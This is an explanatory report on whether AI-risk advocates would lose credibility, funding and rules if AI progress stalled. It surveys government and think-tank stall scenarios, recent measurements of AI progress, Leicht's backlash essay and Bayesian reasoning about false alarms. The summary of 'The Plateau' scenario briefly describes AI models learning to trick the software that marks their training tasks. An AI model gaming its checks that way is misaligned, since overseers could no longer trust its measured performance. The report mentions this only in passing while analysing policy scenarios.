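# Loss of credibility and backlash against AI risk advocates if AI progress stalls

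## What a stall would be and who has been warning about AI

Since the early 2020s, some scientists, charities, company executives and public officials have warned that advanced AI could do severe harm, including causing human extinction, and have called for action to prevent it. Many of these risk advocates' warnings are based on the expectation that AI systems will keep improving fast. If progress stopped for several years, harms that some advocates had predicted for particular years would not occur, and voters, donors and legislators might conclude that the danger had never been real. Advocates could lose their funding and the rules they had won. If progress then resumed, they would have to warn people who remembered the earlier failed predictions.

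AI progress had not stalled by early December 2026, so a loss of credibility for AI risk advocates is still hypothetical. How likely it is depends partly on exactly what would stop and partly on what the advocates have said.

### Stall, perceived stall and market correction

Scaling means building AI systems with ever more computing power ("compute") and data. Stanford University's AI100 project asks a panel of experts every five years to assess the field. Constantin reported in *Stanford AI100 report* (2026) that the panel credits scaling with the main advances since 2021 but thinks it is running into limits, because new high-quality data is scarce and compute for the largest models costs too much.

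A *scaling stall* is a period of years in which more compute and data bring little gain in what the best AI systems can do. A *perceived stall* is a widespread belief that progress has stopped, whether or not it has. A *market correction* is a sharp fall in the value of AI companies and in investment. These need not happen together, though people tend to talk as if they must, and all three might happen in a bad enough year.

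The market correction in the autumn of 2026 was not caused by a scaling stall, and it is hard to read as evidence about what AI systems can do. Between October 6 and November 20, the share price of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for advanced AI, fell 47.5% and the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 17.9%, according to *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026). Over the same weeks, Nvidia reported strong demand for its chips and raised its revenue forecast for 2027. Investors had other worries, including tightening credit, votes against data centers in the midterm elections, and a scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who resigned. Nvidia's shares had their best day in 23 years when the board reinstated him on November 23, but they were falling sharply again within two days, as IBTimes Australia reported in *Nvidia Stock Plunges More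 Than 7% As AI Sell-Off Deepens*.

People can also perceive a stall when there isn't one, as in 2025, when disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 persuaded many commentators that progress had run out. Falling share prices can create the same belief. Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, writes that people like him, who regard AI as a normal technology, prefer market indicators to the testimony of those who work in the industry. That preference is reasonable for someone who distrusts insiders, but it means that a crash caused by interest rates or a boardroom scandal could be mistaken for evidence that the technology had stopped improving.

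Scaling could conceivably stall without the public or investors noticing. Companies could keep finding new uses for existing systems, and customers would see better products every year. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK's Government Office for Science, makes this point about its own slow-progress scenarios. Investors might even be pleased, because a company that stopped training larger models when they were no longer worth it could cut a good part of its computing bill. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent $8.9 billion on computing infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and only 27% of that went on serving paying customers, according to *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business publication Világgazdaság. Training, research and free users took up most of the rest.

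A deliberate slowdown differs from a stall, though the two might look much the same from outside. OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed slowing the development of the most advanced models on safety grounds, and Anthropic has delayed training its next generation by at least six weeks, to January, as Világgazdaság also reported. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants companies to coordinate such a slowdown using perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Kahn described the proposal in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key* (2026). Publishing each model's perplexity alongside the compute used to build it might also help outsiders distinguish a company that is holding back from one that is using more compute for little improvement.

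AI progress could also continue after scaling ends. The AI100 panel expects the next phase to come from better algorithms, smaller models and giving models more time to reason. Advocates would face years without visible progress only if both scaling and these substitutes failed.

### Who could lose credibility

Campaign groups and research charities are the most exposed, since AI risk is their only line of work. They include protest organizations such as PauseAI and research bodies such as the AI Futures Project, which published the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a circle of nonprofits that is still small. An outsider who hears that "the AI safety people" were wrong may not ask which of them made the forecast. METR has some protection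 because its measurements ought to show a stall fairly early, and an organization can gain trust by reporting bad news for its own side. It could still lose donations and the cooperation of the companies that give it access.

Scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award in computing for work that underlies current AI, do not earn their living by warning about it. But by issuing warnings they have risked their professional reputations, and some of the public's willingness to listen the next time eminent researchers sign a joint statement.

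Company leaders who warn about their own products are in an odder position, because their warnings and their sales pitches both rest on the claim that their systems will soon be enormously capable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down while his company was developing its systems at about twice the pace of a year earlier and preparing to sell shares to the public, as ETV Bharat noted in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported his call; Huang and President Trump disagreed with it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A stall would embarrass these executives over both their warnings and their sales pitches, and would please critics who had thought the warnings were advertising. Anthropic would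 still have paying customers, however, which campaign groups do not.

Safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI systems and study their risks. One of them, Britain's AI Security Institute, helped the Government Office for Science write its scenarios. An institute's budget, its access to unreleased models and its ability to hire people whom AI companies would pay far more all depend on ministers continuing to believe that there is something urgent to test.

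Regulators could lose legal authority if AI progress stalls. Frontier-model rules, the legal duties on developers of the most capable models, address harms that have mostly not happened yet, so the officials who enforce them need legislators to believe those harms are coming as well as to accept the rules. In the United States, the rules are still unsettled. Mother Jones describes requirements for independent auditing as taking shape slowly, through state laws, agreements with the White House and wrangling in Congress. If a stall came in the next year or two, many such rules would still be unfinished.

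### Dated, probabilistic and conditional warnings

A stall would discredit some warnings more than others. A *dated warning* is a claim that the danger will, or probably will, arrive by a stated time. A *probabilistic warning* is a claim that the danger has some chance of arriving within a period, but not that it probably will. A *conditional warning* is a claim about what would follow if AI systems reached a stated capability, with no date given. Mother Jones collected an example of each in November 2026.

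Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, put a date on his warning: "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which AI systems build better AI systems at increasing speed. If progress stalled in early 2027 and stayed stalled, his prediction would be false, and anyone could check it against the date he gave.

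Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on OpenAI's board and was speaking for himself, saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. He gave no number in that sentence, but if he meant one in five, he thought there was an 80% chance that neither would happen, so a quiet six months could not prove him wrong. A long run of such warnings with no such event would be evidence against them, because one-in-five events should happen now and then. A stall would therefore count somewhat against a probabilistic warning without contradicting it.

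Ajeya Cotra, a member of METR's technical staff, gives a conditional warning. She expects that "if we go through this feedback loop" of AI improving AI, the resulting systems will be able to develop novel weapons quickly and easily overpower humanity in a conflict. A stall would not count against this claim, because the loop would not have run. But a conditional warning is easy to dismiss as unfalsifiable, since nobody can refute it by waiting. It also gives legislators no particular reason to act this year rather than in ten years, so advocates who want action soon have an incentive to add a date.

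Forecasts also lose their conditions when people repeat them. In the same set of quotations, Cotra says some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. The subtitle of her essay *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) adds a further condition, that the acceleration compounds. A reader who saw only the quotation could fairly remember it in 2028 as a failed prediction.

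Fewer advocates have tied themselves to a near date than the November quotations suggest. According to Mother Jones, most people in the field think the extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months away, and do not regard them as inevitable. A one-year stall would hardly weaken that view. But "a few years" is still a rough date, and a stall of five or six years would run past it.

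### Where progress stood in late 2026

The newest measurements show no stall. On November 5, the day the Nasdaq fell 5.5%, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. Since October 2025, the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), The Indian Express reported. The figure is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI itself, and it saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the following year.

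This is strong evidence against a stall and weaker evidence for the exact speed. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the tests, and that it drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers. METR (2026) disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the argument properly.

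A second METR study followed on November 20, this time of publicly available models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found fast gains that are becoming harder to measure. Some capabilities kept growing exponentially on tasks where a computer can check the answer, but the models did much worse on work that called for judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

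OpenAI's figures come from its researchers' own work, which is messier than a test. Its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) completed 46% of two-to-four-hour assignments without human help in October, up from 23% in March, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The rate for four-to-eight-hour assignments rose from 13% to 35%.

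Skeptics draw less dramatic conclusions from data of this kind. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimated the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time. He got about 16 minutes for real work at OpenAI, after adjusting for faulty assignments and tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from test scores had implied tasks 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. The OpenAI figure grew between June and October, but far more slowly than popular forecasts predicted. Naam is arguing against people who expect superintelligence next year, and his numbers don't support the view that progress has ended.

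Cotra has worked out what METR's finding implies about whether the pace could hold. Capability depends on training compute and on better algorithms. If overall progress doubles while compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must be improving at more than twice their old rate. (If each had supplied half of the earlier growth, algorithms would now have to improve three times as fast, since 1 + 1 becomes 1 + 3.) She assumes they improve two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms requires researchers' labor and compute for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, output varies with the square root of each, so a speed-up of two to three times through labor alone takes roughly four to nine times the labor. Because easy discoveries are made first, she raises her estimate to about ten times, with a good deal of uncertainty, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally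 report about twelve.

Cotra draws an alarming conclusion from this, since better AI should speed up researchers even more. But progress might also slow under the same model. If ideas keep getting harder to find and the human workforce grows only at its old rate, the help from AI has to keep increasing just to maintain the new pace. A lack of money could also slow progress. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. If so, a market correction could help cause a real slowdown even if progress had not slowed beforehand. Lenders have already become warier. According to Világgazdaság, the extra interest that bond investors demand for the risk of lending to CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, rose by more than five and a half percentage points over three months.

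Experts disagree about how likely a slowdown is. The AI100 panel thinks that scaling has reached its limits but expects other methods to take over. The Government Office for Science based two of its five scenarios for 2030 on slower progress and declined to estimate how likely any of them was. Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI risk advocate who writes a widely read AI newsletter as thezvi, says in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a system able to fully automate AI research has a somewhat less than even chance of arriving in 2027. If nobody acts to slow development, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to it by the end of 2028. He tells his readers to prepare for very fast progress, but also says that a plan is not a good one if it assumes the crucial events happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they take longer.

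## What published stall scenarios say about safety bodies and warnings

Governments and think tanks have described plausible futures in which AI progress slows or stops, mostly so that officials can check whether plans made for fast progress would still make sense. The writers usually don't assign probabilities to these scenarios, so readers can't use them to estimate how likely a backlash against risk advocates would be. Still, many well-informed people have thought through the effects of a stall, and it is useful to know whether a loss of credibility was one they considered.

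### Two slow futures for British officials

"AI Disappoints" has the weakest technology of the five futures in the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025). Officials wrote the scenarios quickly in 2023 to inform that November's AI Safety Summit, and published them in April 2025. In the story, companies delay several high-profile AI systems in 2025 because the systems keep making mistakes. Investors pull out, causing a brief financial crisis, and many start-ups fail. The media ridicule AI companies for promising too much. By 2030 AI has improved a little, most people are indifferent to it, and some firms hide their products' use of AI in case it puts customers off.

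In reality, capital spending by the largest technology firms more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, as the Government Office for Science noted when it revised its scenarios. The story is still useful because it shows what its writers thought would follow a bust.

In the report's stall scenario, the companies take the blame because their products did not do what they had promised. The scenario leaves out the people who had warned that AI was dangerous. This is a little odd, because the same report describes the open letter of March 2023, in which prominent researchers and entrepreneurs asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Journalists who were mocking AI companies in 2025 would surely also have mocked the people who had wanted to halt the work out of fear.

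In "AI Disappoints", AI improves slowly, which gives safety researchers time to make several breakthroughs. The officials scored the scenario four out of five for safety and three out of five for global cooperation, the highest cooperation score of the five futures. They did not explain who would fund safety research after investors moved their money to fusion energy and quantum computing.

A stall could strengthen or weaken AI regulation. In the scenario, several cases of misuse lead the public to call for better regulation. The Government Office for Science thought a slowdown could make it easier for countries to agree on how to regulate AI, but it also saw a risk that policymakers would deprioritize the issue. Firms that no longer admit to using AI would be harder to regulate in either case. The office suggested that ministers consider maintaining Britain's AI skills and infrastructure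 during the slowdown, because bigger advances might come after 2030. On safety, it asked them not to neglect existing problems such as disinformation, which is a much smaller request than asking them to watch for the next breakthrough.

In "AI Disrupts the Workforce", another scenario from the same set, people hear warnings of extinction less often than they did in the early 2020s. AI has become very good at particular jobs without becoming very general, and the public is angry about unemployment instead. The officials scored the scenario four out of five for capability, so it does not describe a stall. Advocates could apparently lose their audience even while AI was advancing, without being shown to be wrong.

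Thinks, a research company, tested the five scenarios with 32 members of the public in three places, each of whom attended one workshop in person and one online. They preferred "AI Disappoints" because it frightened them least. One participant said that in this future "society is still here, and jobs are still here". The main risk they saw was wasted money, which some were happy to accept in return for less danger. Some said that safety and constraints could be relaxed somewhat in such a world to get more out of the technology, as long as this did not come at the expense of safety. Others wanted development to stay slow and cautious.

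The organizers had told participants that "constraints" included stricter regulation and stronger laws. So a few people who agreed across the workshops that safety mattered most would still loosen the rules if AI turned out to be weak. This is some evidence for one step in the predicted backlash, though 32 people is a very small number and the office said the exercise was smaller and faster than it should have been. The participants were also reacting to a summary of a calm future and had not lived through years of warnings that failed to come true.

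Their reason was to unlock the technology's potential, and the office recorded no complaint that experts had misled them. Someone who relaxes the rules because AI is weak can change their mind when it gets stronger, but someone who has stopped believing the experts would have nothing to prompt that change, since the news would come from the experts.

In June 2026 the office replaced "AI Disappoints" with "Slow Burn" because officials now thought AI was unlikely to disappoint conclusively. Even their lowest capability score stood for systems substantially better than those of 2026. In "Slow Burn", progress slows after 2028 because computing power is short, current model designs reach their limits, and good data for specialized work is hard to get. A market correction in 2028 tightens credit and destroys many start-ups, but the big technology companies survive, Britain avoids a recession, and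 the market has mostly recovered by 2030.

In the 2023 version, the Government Office for Science expected a slowdown to give safety researchers time, but in the 2026 version it wrote that cutbacks in investment had constrained their work. Both could be true, since researchers can have more years to solve a problem and less money to solve it with. But the office devoted only one sentence to the cutbacks and did not say whose investment it meant. Its published comparison of the old and new scenarios covers changes in access and adoption but omits this one. It also scored both futures four out of five for safety, which it now calls "security". In "Slow Burn", defenses against AI-enabled attacks generally keep pace with the attackers through 2030, so the cuts do not seem to have done much harm by then.

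"Slow Burn" describes considerable public opposition to AI. Populist parties campaign against the technology, and some hospitals, schools and courts hold back from using it. Hostile states have sent persuasive AI agents to talk to voters online. Advocates who had warned about manipulation would have plenty of evidence to cite, but those who had warned about extinction would have a harder time defending their warnings and might resent being told that both groups had made the same argument.

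The office also looked ahead to 2040, and this part of "Slow Burn" comes closest to the fear behind talk of a backlash. The office thought slower progress could make institutions more likely to be surprised by a sudden breakthrough later. If current designs have reached their limits, the next advance will probably come from a new one, and its effects could be far larger. Organizations might use the quiet years to prepare, or they might be caught off guard. An institution can be unprepared because little has happened for a while, even if it never lost faith in anyone's warnings.

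A second slow-progress scenario in the 2026 set, "Open Frontier", has the same low capability score but much more harm. Conflict disrupts the supply of chips, models that anyone can download nearly catch up with the best private ones, and criminals generally outpace defenders. Warnings about misuse would look right in that world despite the slowdown, because a stall makes a warning a false alarm only if the predicted harm depended on further progress.

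### A plateau with two endings

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, published a stall scenario in which governments are free to act. In "The Plateau" (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025, in *Advanced AI*), developers run out of high-quality data in 2026. To get round the shortage, companies train models on tasks that software can mark automatically, but the models learn to trick the software and the gains do not carry over to other work. Funding for new data centers dries up as a trade war raises costs, and defense analysts stop expecting AI to deliver a decisive military advantage. In early 2027 the leading company, FrontierAI, stakes everything on one last training run with five times the compute of any public model, and the scenario then splits into different outcomes.

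In the ending called "A Bright Winter", the run delivers only modest gains. FrontierAI's chief executive makes an off-hand remark about a possible "AI winter", a period when interest and funding in the field collapse, and AI stocks plunge. Start-ups fold or turn to consulting. Everyday use of AI still goes fairly well. Doctors use it and check its recommendations, prices stay low, and by 2029 most people regard it as just another tool.

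In the scenario by Özcan and colleagues, share prices have collapsed, "AI winter" is in the headlines, and the AI-designed bioweapon that people feared has not appeared. A backlash against risk advocates would have fit here, but nobody in the story revisits the people who had feared the weapon. Özcan and colleagues explain its absence by saying that specialized biological models still cannot simulate the relevant mutations accurately and that new international protocols have made the supply of biological materials more secure. The protocols are a precaution, so precautions get some of the credit. Advocates would no doubt stress the protocols and their critics the weakness of the models, and the public would have little means of judging between them.

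In the other ending, "Decentralised Mayhem", FrontierAI's gamble succeeds and its new system works reliably for long periods, but policymakers treat it as an isolated success. Four months later OmniAI, a company known for giving its models away, develops a rival that is good at persuasion and at finding weaknesses in software. It releases the model with protections against malicious retraining but holds back the software that turns it into a reliable agent. Civil society groups again call for regulation. Governments, especially in the European Union, are unconvinced because freely available models help them run public services without handing over sensitive data.

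In December 2027 a group of researchers defeats the protections, and uncensored versions spread online. OmniAI urgently warns organizations around the world to upgrade their cybersecurity, but few take the warnings seriously. Automated attacks then overwhelm small companies, shops and local governments. The public gets angry at the whole AI industry, making little distinction between the firms that give models away and those that don't.

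This is the only one of these official and think-tank narratives in which people ignore an urgent warning after a plateau. Policymakers in it have become complacent about the technology, but there is no sign that they have come to distrust the people who warn about it. The scenario mentions no earlier warning that failed. Governments decline to regulate because they find open models useful, and the scenario doesn't explain why organizations dismiss OmniAI's warning. They may have thought it hypocritical for a company to demand expensive upgrades to deal with a model it had just released. The pause in progress also lasts only about a year, which is hardly long enough to count as a scaling stall or for people to start resenting old predictions.

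Within months of the first attacks, the United States, the European Union and China pass matching laws that ban the open publication of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The largest public models in the story had already passed 10²⁷ by mid-2026, so the ban covers the frontier and models well behind it. The European Union also turns its cybersecurity agency into a police force with emergency powers. Advocates get much of what they asked for, but too late to recall the models already released.

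*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), an OECD working paper that does not represent the organization's official views, also includes a stall scenario. The scenario, "Progress Stalls", describes the most complete halt of all. In it, the best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025 and score the same on all nine of the OECD's measures of ability, from language to robotics. The paper compares this to passenger aircraft, which got much faster between 1930 and 1960 and then stayed at about 500 knots because drag made higher speeds impractical.

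The scenario describes technical abilities and contains nothing about safety institutes, funding or warnings, although its writers interviewed Yoshua Bengio and a staff member at Britain's AI Security Institute. They do raise the possibility that public caution or government policy might halt progress. Advocates would then look like people who had stopped a valuable technology, and anyone who lost money or a job as a result might dislike them for it. Their predictions would not seem to have failed, since the conditions for the danger would never have arisen.

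Part of this scenario is already out of date. Hobbs and colleagues assume that the length of software tasks AI can complete half the time will level off at about four hours of human work. By February 2026, the month their paper appeared, it had reached 12 hours, according to METR measurements cited by the Government Office for Science. If a stall began now, AI systems would be more capable than those in the paper, and so could cause harm in more ways during the stall.

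### Essays that predict a backlash

Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI policy, argues directly that a backlash is likely. He wrote *Bubble Politics* after the disappointment over GPT-5, and reported that policymakers were already asking what the supposed flop meant for AI. He expects a market correction and a perceived stall, but not a stall in scaling. He thinks the leading developers would keep advancing through a crash because most of the money for the next few years of computing power is already committed.

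His argument starts with investors who have bet on futures that cannot all happen. Some are betting that a few countries will run AI for the whole world, and others that every country will have its own computing capacity. Some expect model developers to capture most of the revenue, and others have backed firms that build products on those models. As it becomes clear which future is arriving, investments in the others lose their value, even if AI is doing very well.

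Politics then makes the losses worse. AI companies need governments to waive planning and energy restrictions, to be lenient on copyright, and to buy their products. If politicians in Washington decide that AI has stalled, their support weakens, which worries investors further. Many AI shareholders already suspect that AI spending is a bubble, so some will sell at the first bad news. Eventually the public believes that the AI bubble has burst, regardless of how research is progressing.

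Leicht thinks people who work on AI policy are especially exposed to that belief, because most of them built their reputations on correctly predicting that AI would progress faster than others expected. He predicts four consequences.

The people who have done the most to persuade governments to take AI seriously would lose credibility. For years, he writes, they have highlighted the most impressive test results and investment figures and kept quiet about the less impressive ones. Officials keep their notes and old policy memos and will check them. AI developers would suffer most because they made the boldest public predictions.

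Policies that promote AI would also lose support. Governments justified subsidies and faster permits for data centers with the promise of unstoppable progress. Environmentalists, trade unions, copyright holders and critics of big technology companies lost those arguments and would raise their objections again.

Policies against catastrophic risks would weaken because they depend on people believing in fast progress. According to Leicht, they have no secure political support to fall back on, because the American right dislikes the regulation and the left dislikes the Silicon Valley premise that AI is about to transform the world.

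Populist campaigns against AI would become more attractive. Politicians have so far had some reason to listen to specialists, who have mostly been right about the technology. If the bubble burst, politicians would have an excuse to stop listening and push through a crackdown on AI over its effect on jobs or the power of technology companies.

Leicht's third prediction implies fewer rules and his fourth implies more, though about different things. The second would hurt the advocates' main opponents, who want AI to go faster, so advocates might end up no weaker relative to them. Leicht offers no data for any of these predictions, only an insider's sense of how policymakers think. One step in his argument has some support. It assumes that people treat share prices as evidence about the technology, and Hanania says that people like himself do.

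Leicht himself finds it very plausible that money would simply move from losing AI companies to winning ones, without a general crash. He also thinks a small crash might be productive if serious people kept their credibility, since it could separate the policy debate from the success or failure of particular products. But he doubts that careful wording in past forecasts would protect anyone after a crash. Some forecasters had moved their dates back, and others had only ever predicted a milder kind of AI, but politicians had heard little of this. He advises advocates to keep a low profile after a crash rather than try to explain it to them. If he is right, the difference between warnings that name a date and conditional warnings matters less in practice than it should.

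Some advocates had worried about losing credibility since 2023, when well-known AI scientists and company heads endorsed warnings about extinction and politicians began to respond. These advocates thought the success had come too soon, because AI capable of killing everyone was probably more than ten years away, and perhaps twenty or thirty. They expected that by 2028 people would have enjoyed the benefits of AI and suffered its everyday harms, such as bias and misinformation, and the talk of extinction would look silly. They compared it to *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 book on resource depletion that many people remember as a false alarm. They expected the danger to become acute in the 2030s, when advocates would need the support of political leaders more than ever but would find it harder to get, because those leaders would remember that advocates had embarrassed them.

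This argument applies even without a stall, as long as AI takes longer than the public had gathered from the news. Other advocates objected that AI would keep doing impressive things in the meantime, so nobody would think the alarm had been foolish. Events since 2023 have mostly supported them. But their objection depends on visible progress, which a scaling stall would end.

A further objection, which is harder to answer, is that people would stay uneasy even if research stagnated, because of AI companions, the automation of office work and harm from existing systems. If applications stagnated too, the cause would probably be something like a financial crisis, which would give people other things to think about. One reply was that a technology people happily use every day comes to seem safe, and another was that anyone who had slowed it down would be blamed for the delay. "Slow Burn" fits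 the objection better and "A Bright Winter" fits the replies better, so the published scenarios do not settle the matter either.

| Scenario or argument | Who gets the blame | Safety funding | Rules | Later warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AI Disappoints", Government Office for Science | AI companies, for overpromising | No mention; research gains time | The public wants more; policymakers may lose interest | No mention |
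| "Slow Burn", Government Office for Science | No one group; the public opposes AI | Investment cuts constrain research | No new British policy, by design | Institutions may be surprised by a breakthrough |
| "A Bright Winter", Özcan and colleagues | No one | No mention | International biosecurity protocols emerge | No mention |
| "Decentralised Mayhem", Özcan and colleagues | The whole AI industry | No mention | Governments hold off, then ban open release of large models | Few heed the developer |
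| "Progress Stalls", Hobbs and colleagues | No one | No mention | A possible cause of the stall | No mention |
| *Bubble Politics*, Leicht | Developers most, then everyone in AI policy | No mention | Weaker safety policy, stronger populist crackdowns | Officials compare them with old memos |
| The worry of 2023 | Advocates and the politicians who backed them | No mention | Harder to win when most needed | Least believed when the danger is greatest |

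### Why the scenarios leave advocates alone

The AI Security Institute survives in "Slow Burn" partly because the British scenarios are policy-off. Officials wrote them assuming no new action by the British government, so that departments could test their own ideas against them. Closing the institute or repealing a law would be a new action, so including either would defeat that purpose. In its 2025 report, the Government Office for Science called it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030. The institute's survival in the scenario is therefore no evidence that it would survive a real stall.

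But the restriction covers only British policy. "Slow Burn" has foreign governments make increasing use of trade controls, so it could also have had Washington shut down its own testing body, donors abandon safety charities, or newspapers mock Geoffrey Hinton without breaking the rule. It focuses on capabilities, markets, jobs and security, which most departments need to plan for, and the reputation of a few hundred campaigners and researchers may have seemed too minor to include. The AI Security Institute, which contributed to the 2026 set, was also unlikely to suggest a future in which nobody wanted it, although the ridicule in the 2023 version doesn't mention advocates either.

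"The Plateau" is a better test, because governments in it pass laws and expand agencies when the story needs them to. Özcan and colleagues could have included the closure of an institute or the repeal of a law in "A Bright Winter", but they included neither. This is only weak evidence against the idea that a stall would obviously lead to a backlash, because a few writers covering five futures and ten endings will leave out many things that would really happen.

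The essays describe advocates losing credibility, but neither Leicht nor the worriers of 2023 assumed that scaling would stop. Leicht's crash happens while AI keeps improving, and the embarrassment that the 2023 worriers described comes from progress that is slower than advertised. None of them predicted that a safety institute would close or that safety charities would lose their donors. The only published support here for a loss of funding is a sentence in "Slow Burn" about investment cutbacks, which follow from a market correction. Safety researchers in that story have less to spend because investors have less to give, which doesn't require anyone to have stopped believing them.

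## How a warning that does not come true changes trust in the next one

If several years pass without the harm an advocate warned about, the amount of trust they deserve to lose depends on what they said would happen, by when, and how confidently. In practice, the loss also depends on what listeners thought the advocate had said.

### What people mean by crying wolf

In Aesop's fable, a shepherd boy shouts that a wolf is attacking the village flock. The villagers run to help and find no wolf. After he does this two or three times, they stop coming, and when a real wolf appears, it kills the sheep. The usual moral is that nobody believes a liar even when he tells the truth.

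People now use "crying wolf" much more loosely. They apply it to any *false alarm*, a warning followed by no harm within the period it covered, even when the person who gave it was honest and had good reasons. They also apply it to forecasts whose period has not ended. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would become smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, a forecast that cannot be proved wrong before 2043. Critics accused him of crying wolf only months after he began giving warnings.

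A false alarm gives listeners much less reason to doubt the speaker's other claims than a lie does, and sometimes hardly any, because unlikely dangers mostly don't happen. A forecast with more than fifteen years left has not failed, though a listener could reasonably become slightly more doubtful as the years pass. Still, the *cry-wolf effect*, in which people respond less to a warning because of earlier false alarms, can hurt an honest advocate as badly as a liar.

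### How far trust should fall

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief from evidence, shows how much a false alarm should reduce trust in the person who raised it. Suppose a listener is 70% sure that a warner is reliable, meaning that the danger is as likely as the warner says. Otherwise the warner is an alarmist, and the danger has a 1% chance of happening each year. Five years pass and the danger doesn't happen.

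If the warner had said the risk was 10% a year, and was reliable, the chance of five quiet years was 0.9⁵, or 0.59. If the warner was an alarmist and the risk was really 1% a year, the chance was 0.99⁵, or 0.95. The listener began 70% confident that the warner was reliable, and multiplies each chance by the matching starting belief. This gives 0.70 × 0.59 = 0.413 for the reliable warner and 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.285 for the alarmist. Trust is now the reliable warner's share of the total, 0.413 ÷ (0.413 + 0.285), or about 59%, which is eleven percentage points lower than before.

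If the warner had instead said 90% within five years, a reliable warning would be followed by five quiet years only one time in ten. Trust would then fall to 0.07 ÷ (0.07 + 0.285), or about 20%. Trust in the warner who said 10% a year would take almost 24 quiet years to fall that far.

The danger a listener expects depends on how much they trust the warner. If the warner is reliable, the stated figure is right, and if the warner is an alarmist, the true figure is lower. Before the five years begin, the listener can average the two figures, weighting each by how likely it is to be right. If the warner repeats the same claim afterwards, the listener can redo the calculation with the new level of trust.

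| What the listener hears | Chance of harm the listener first expects within five years | Trust after five quiet years | Chance the listener expects for the next five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| "10% a year" | 30% | 59% | 26% |
| "90% within five years" | 64% | 20% | 22% |
| "It will happen within five years" (taken as 99%) | 71% | 2% | 7% |

The confident warner is more than twice as persuasive at first and slightly less persuasive after the warning does not come true. Advocates who expect the next two years to decide everything might accept that tradeoff, but those who think the danger is more likely to come in the 2030s should be wary of it. Someone who believes the figure is 90% ought to say so anyway. Even the listener who has lost most of their trust in the confident warner still expects a 22% chance of disaster. That is ample reason to take precautions, so the villagers in the fable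 were wrong to ignore the later warning.

Trust in a conditional warning should stay at 70% through a stall, because AI would not have reached the capability the warning depends on. But many advocates also said that AI would reach it soon, and a stall would count against them on that. A careful listener would doubt their timing and keep an open mind about the danger. A busy legislator may not take the time to judge the two claims separately.

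Quiet years also follow a warning that leads people to prevent the harm. Before 2000, programmers spent more than a decade repairing software that stored years as two digits, and governments spent billions. Little went wrong on January 1, and many people remember the episode as a panic. Listeners seldom know that precautions removed the danger. If the listener in the example did know, trust in the warner would rise slightly, to 71%, because five quiet years would then be certain if the warner was right.

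Many people would also start well below 70%. The venture investor Sarah Guo said at a conference in late 2024 that people had once thought everything from trains to electricity would end the world. There is little historical evidence for this. Some Victorian doctors thought rail travel caused madness, and New Yorkers feared electrocution by overhead wires after one killed a telegraph worker in public, but neither group seems to have expected human extinction. Some laypeople did fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth, and physicists explained why it would not. AI experts have not jointly offered similar reassurance. Still, a listener who shares Guo's view might start at 30%, and would fall to 21% if the cautious warning did not come true or to 4% if the confident one did not.

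### Hearing "10%" as "it will happen"

The last row of the table covers listeners who ignore the stated probability and so judge the warner on a claim the warner never made. If they hear "10% a year" as a near-certainty within five years, they cut their trust to about 2%, and if they hear it as a complete certainty, they cut it to zero.

In Kat Woods's *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* (2022), villagers hear that there is a 5% chance of a wolf, find none, and conclude that the boy got his probabilities wrong. By the third day nobody comes, and the wolf eats them all. One of Woods's readers pointed out that the villagers have misunderstood the boy if he says every day that there is a 5% chance of a wolf that evening, but have good reason to ignore him if he shouts "Wolf!" whenever he thinks the chance is at least 5%, as people ignore oversensitive car alarms.

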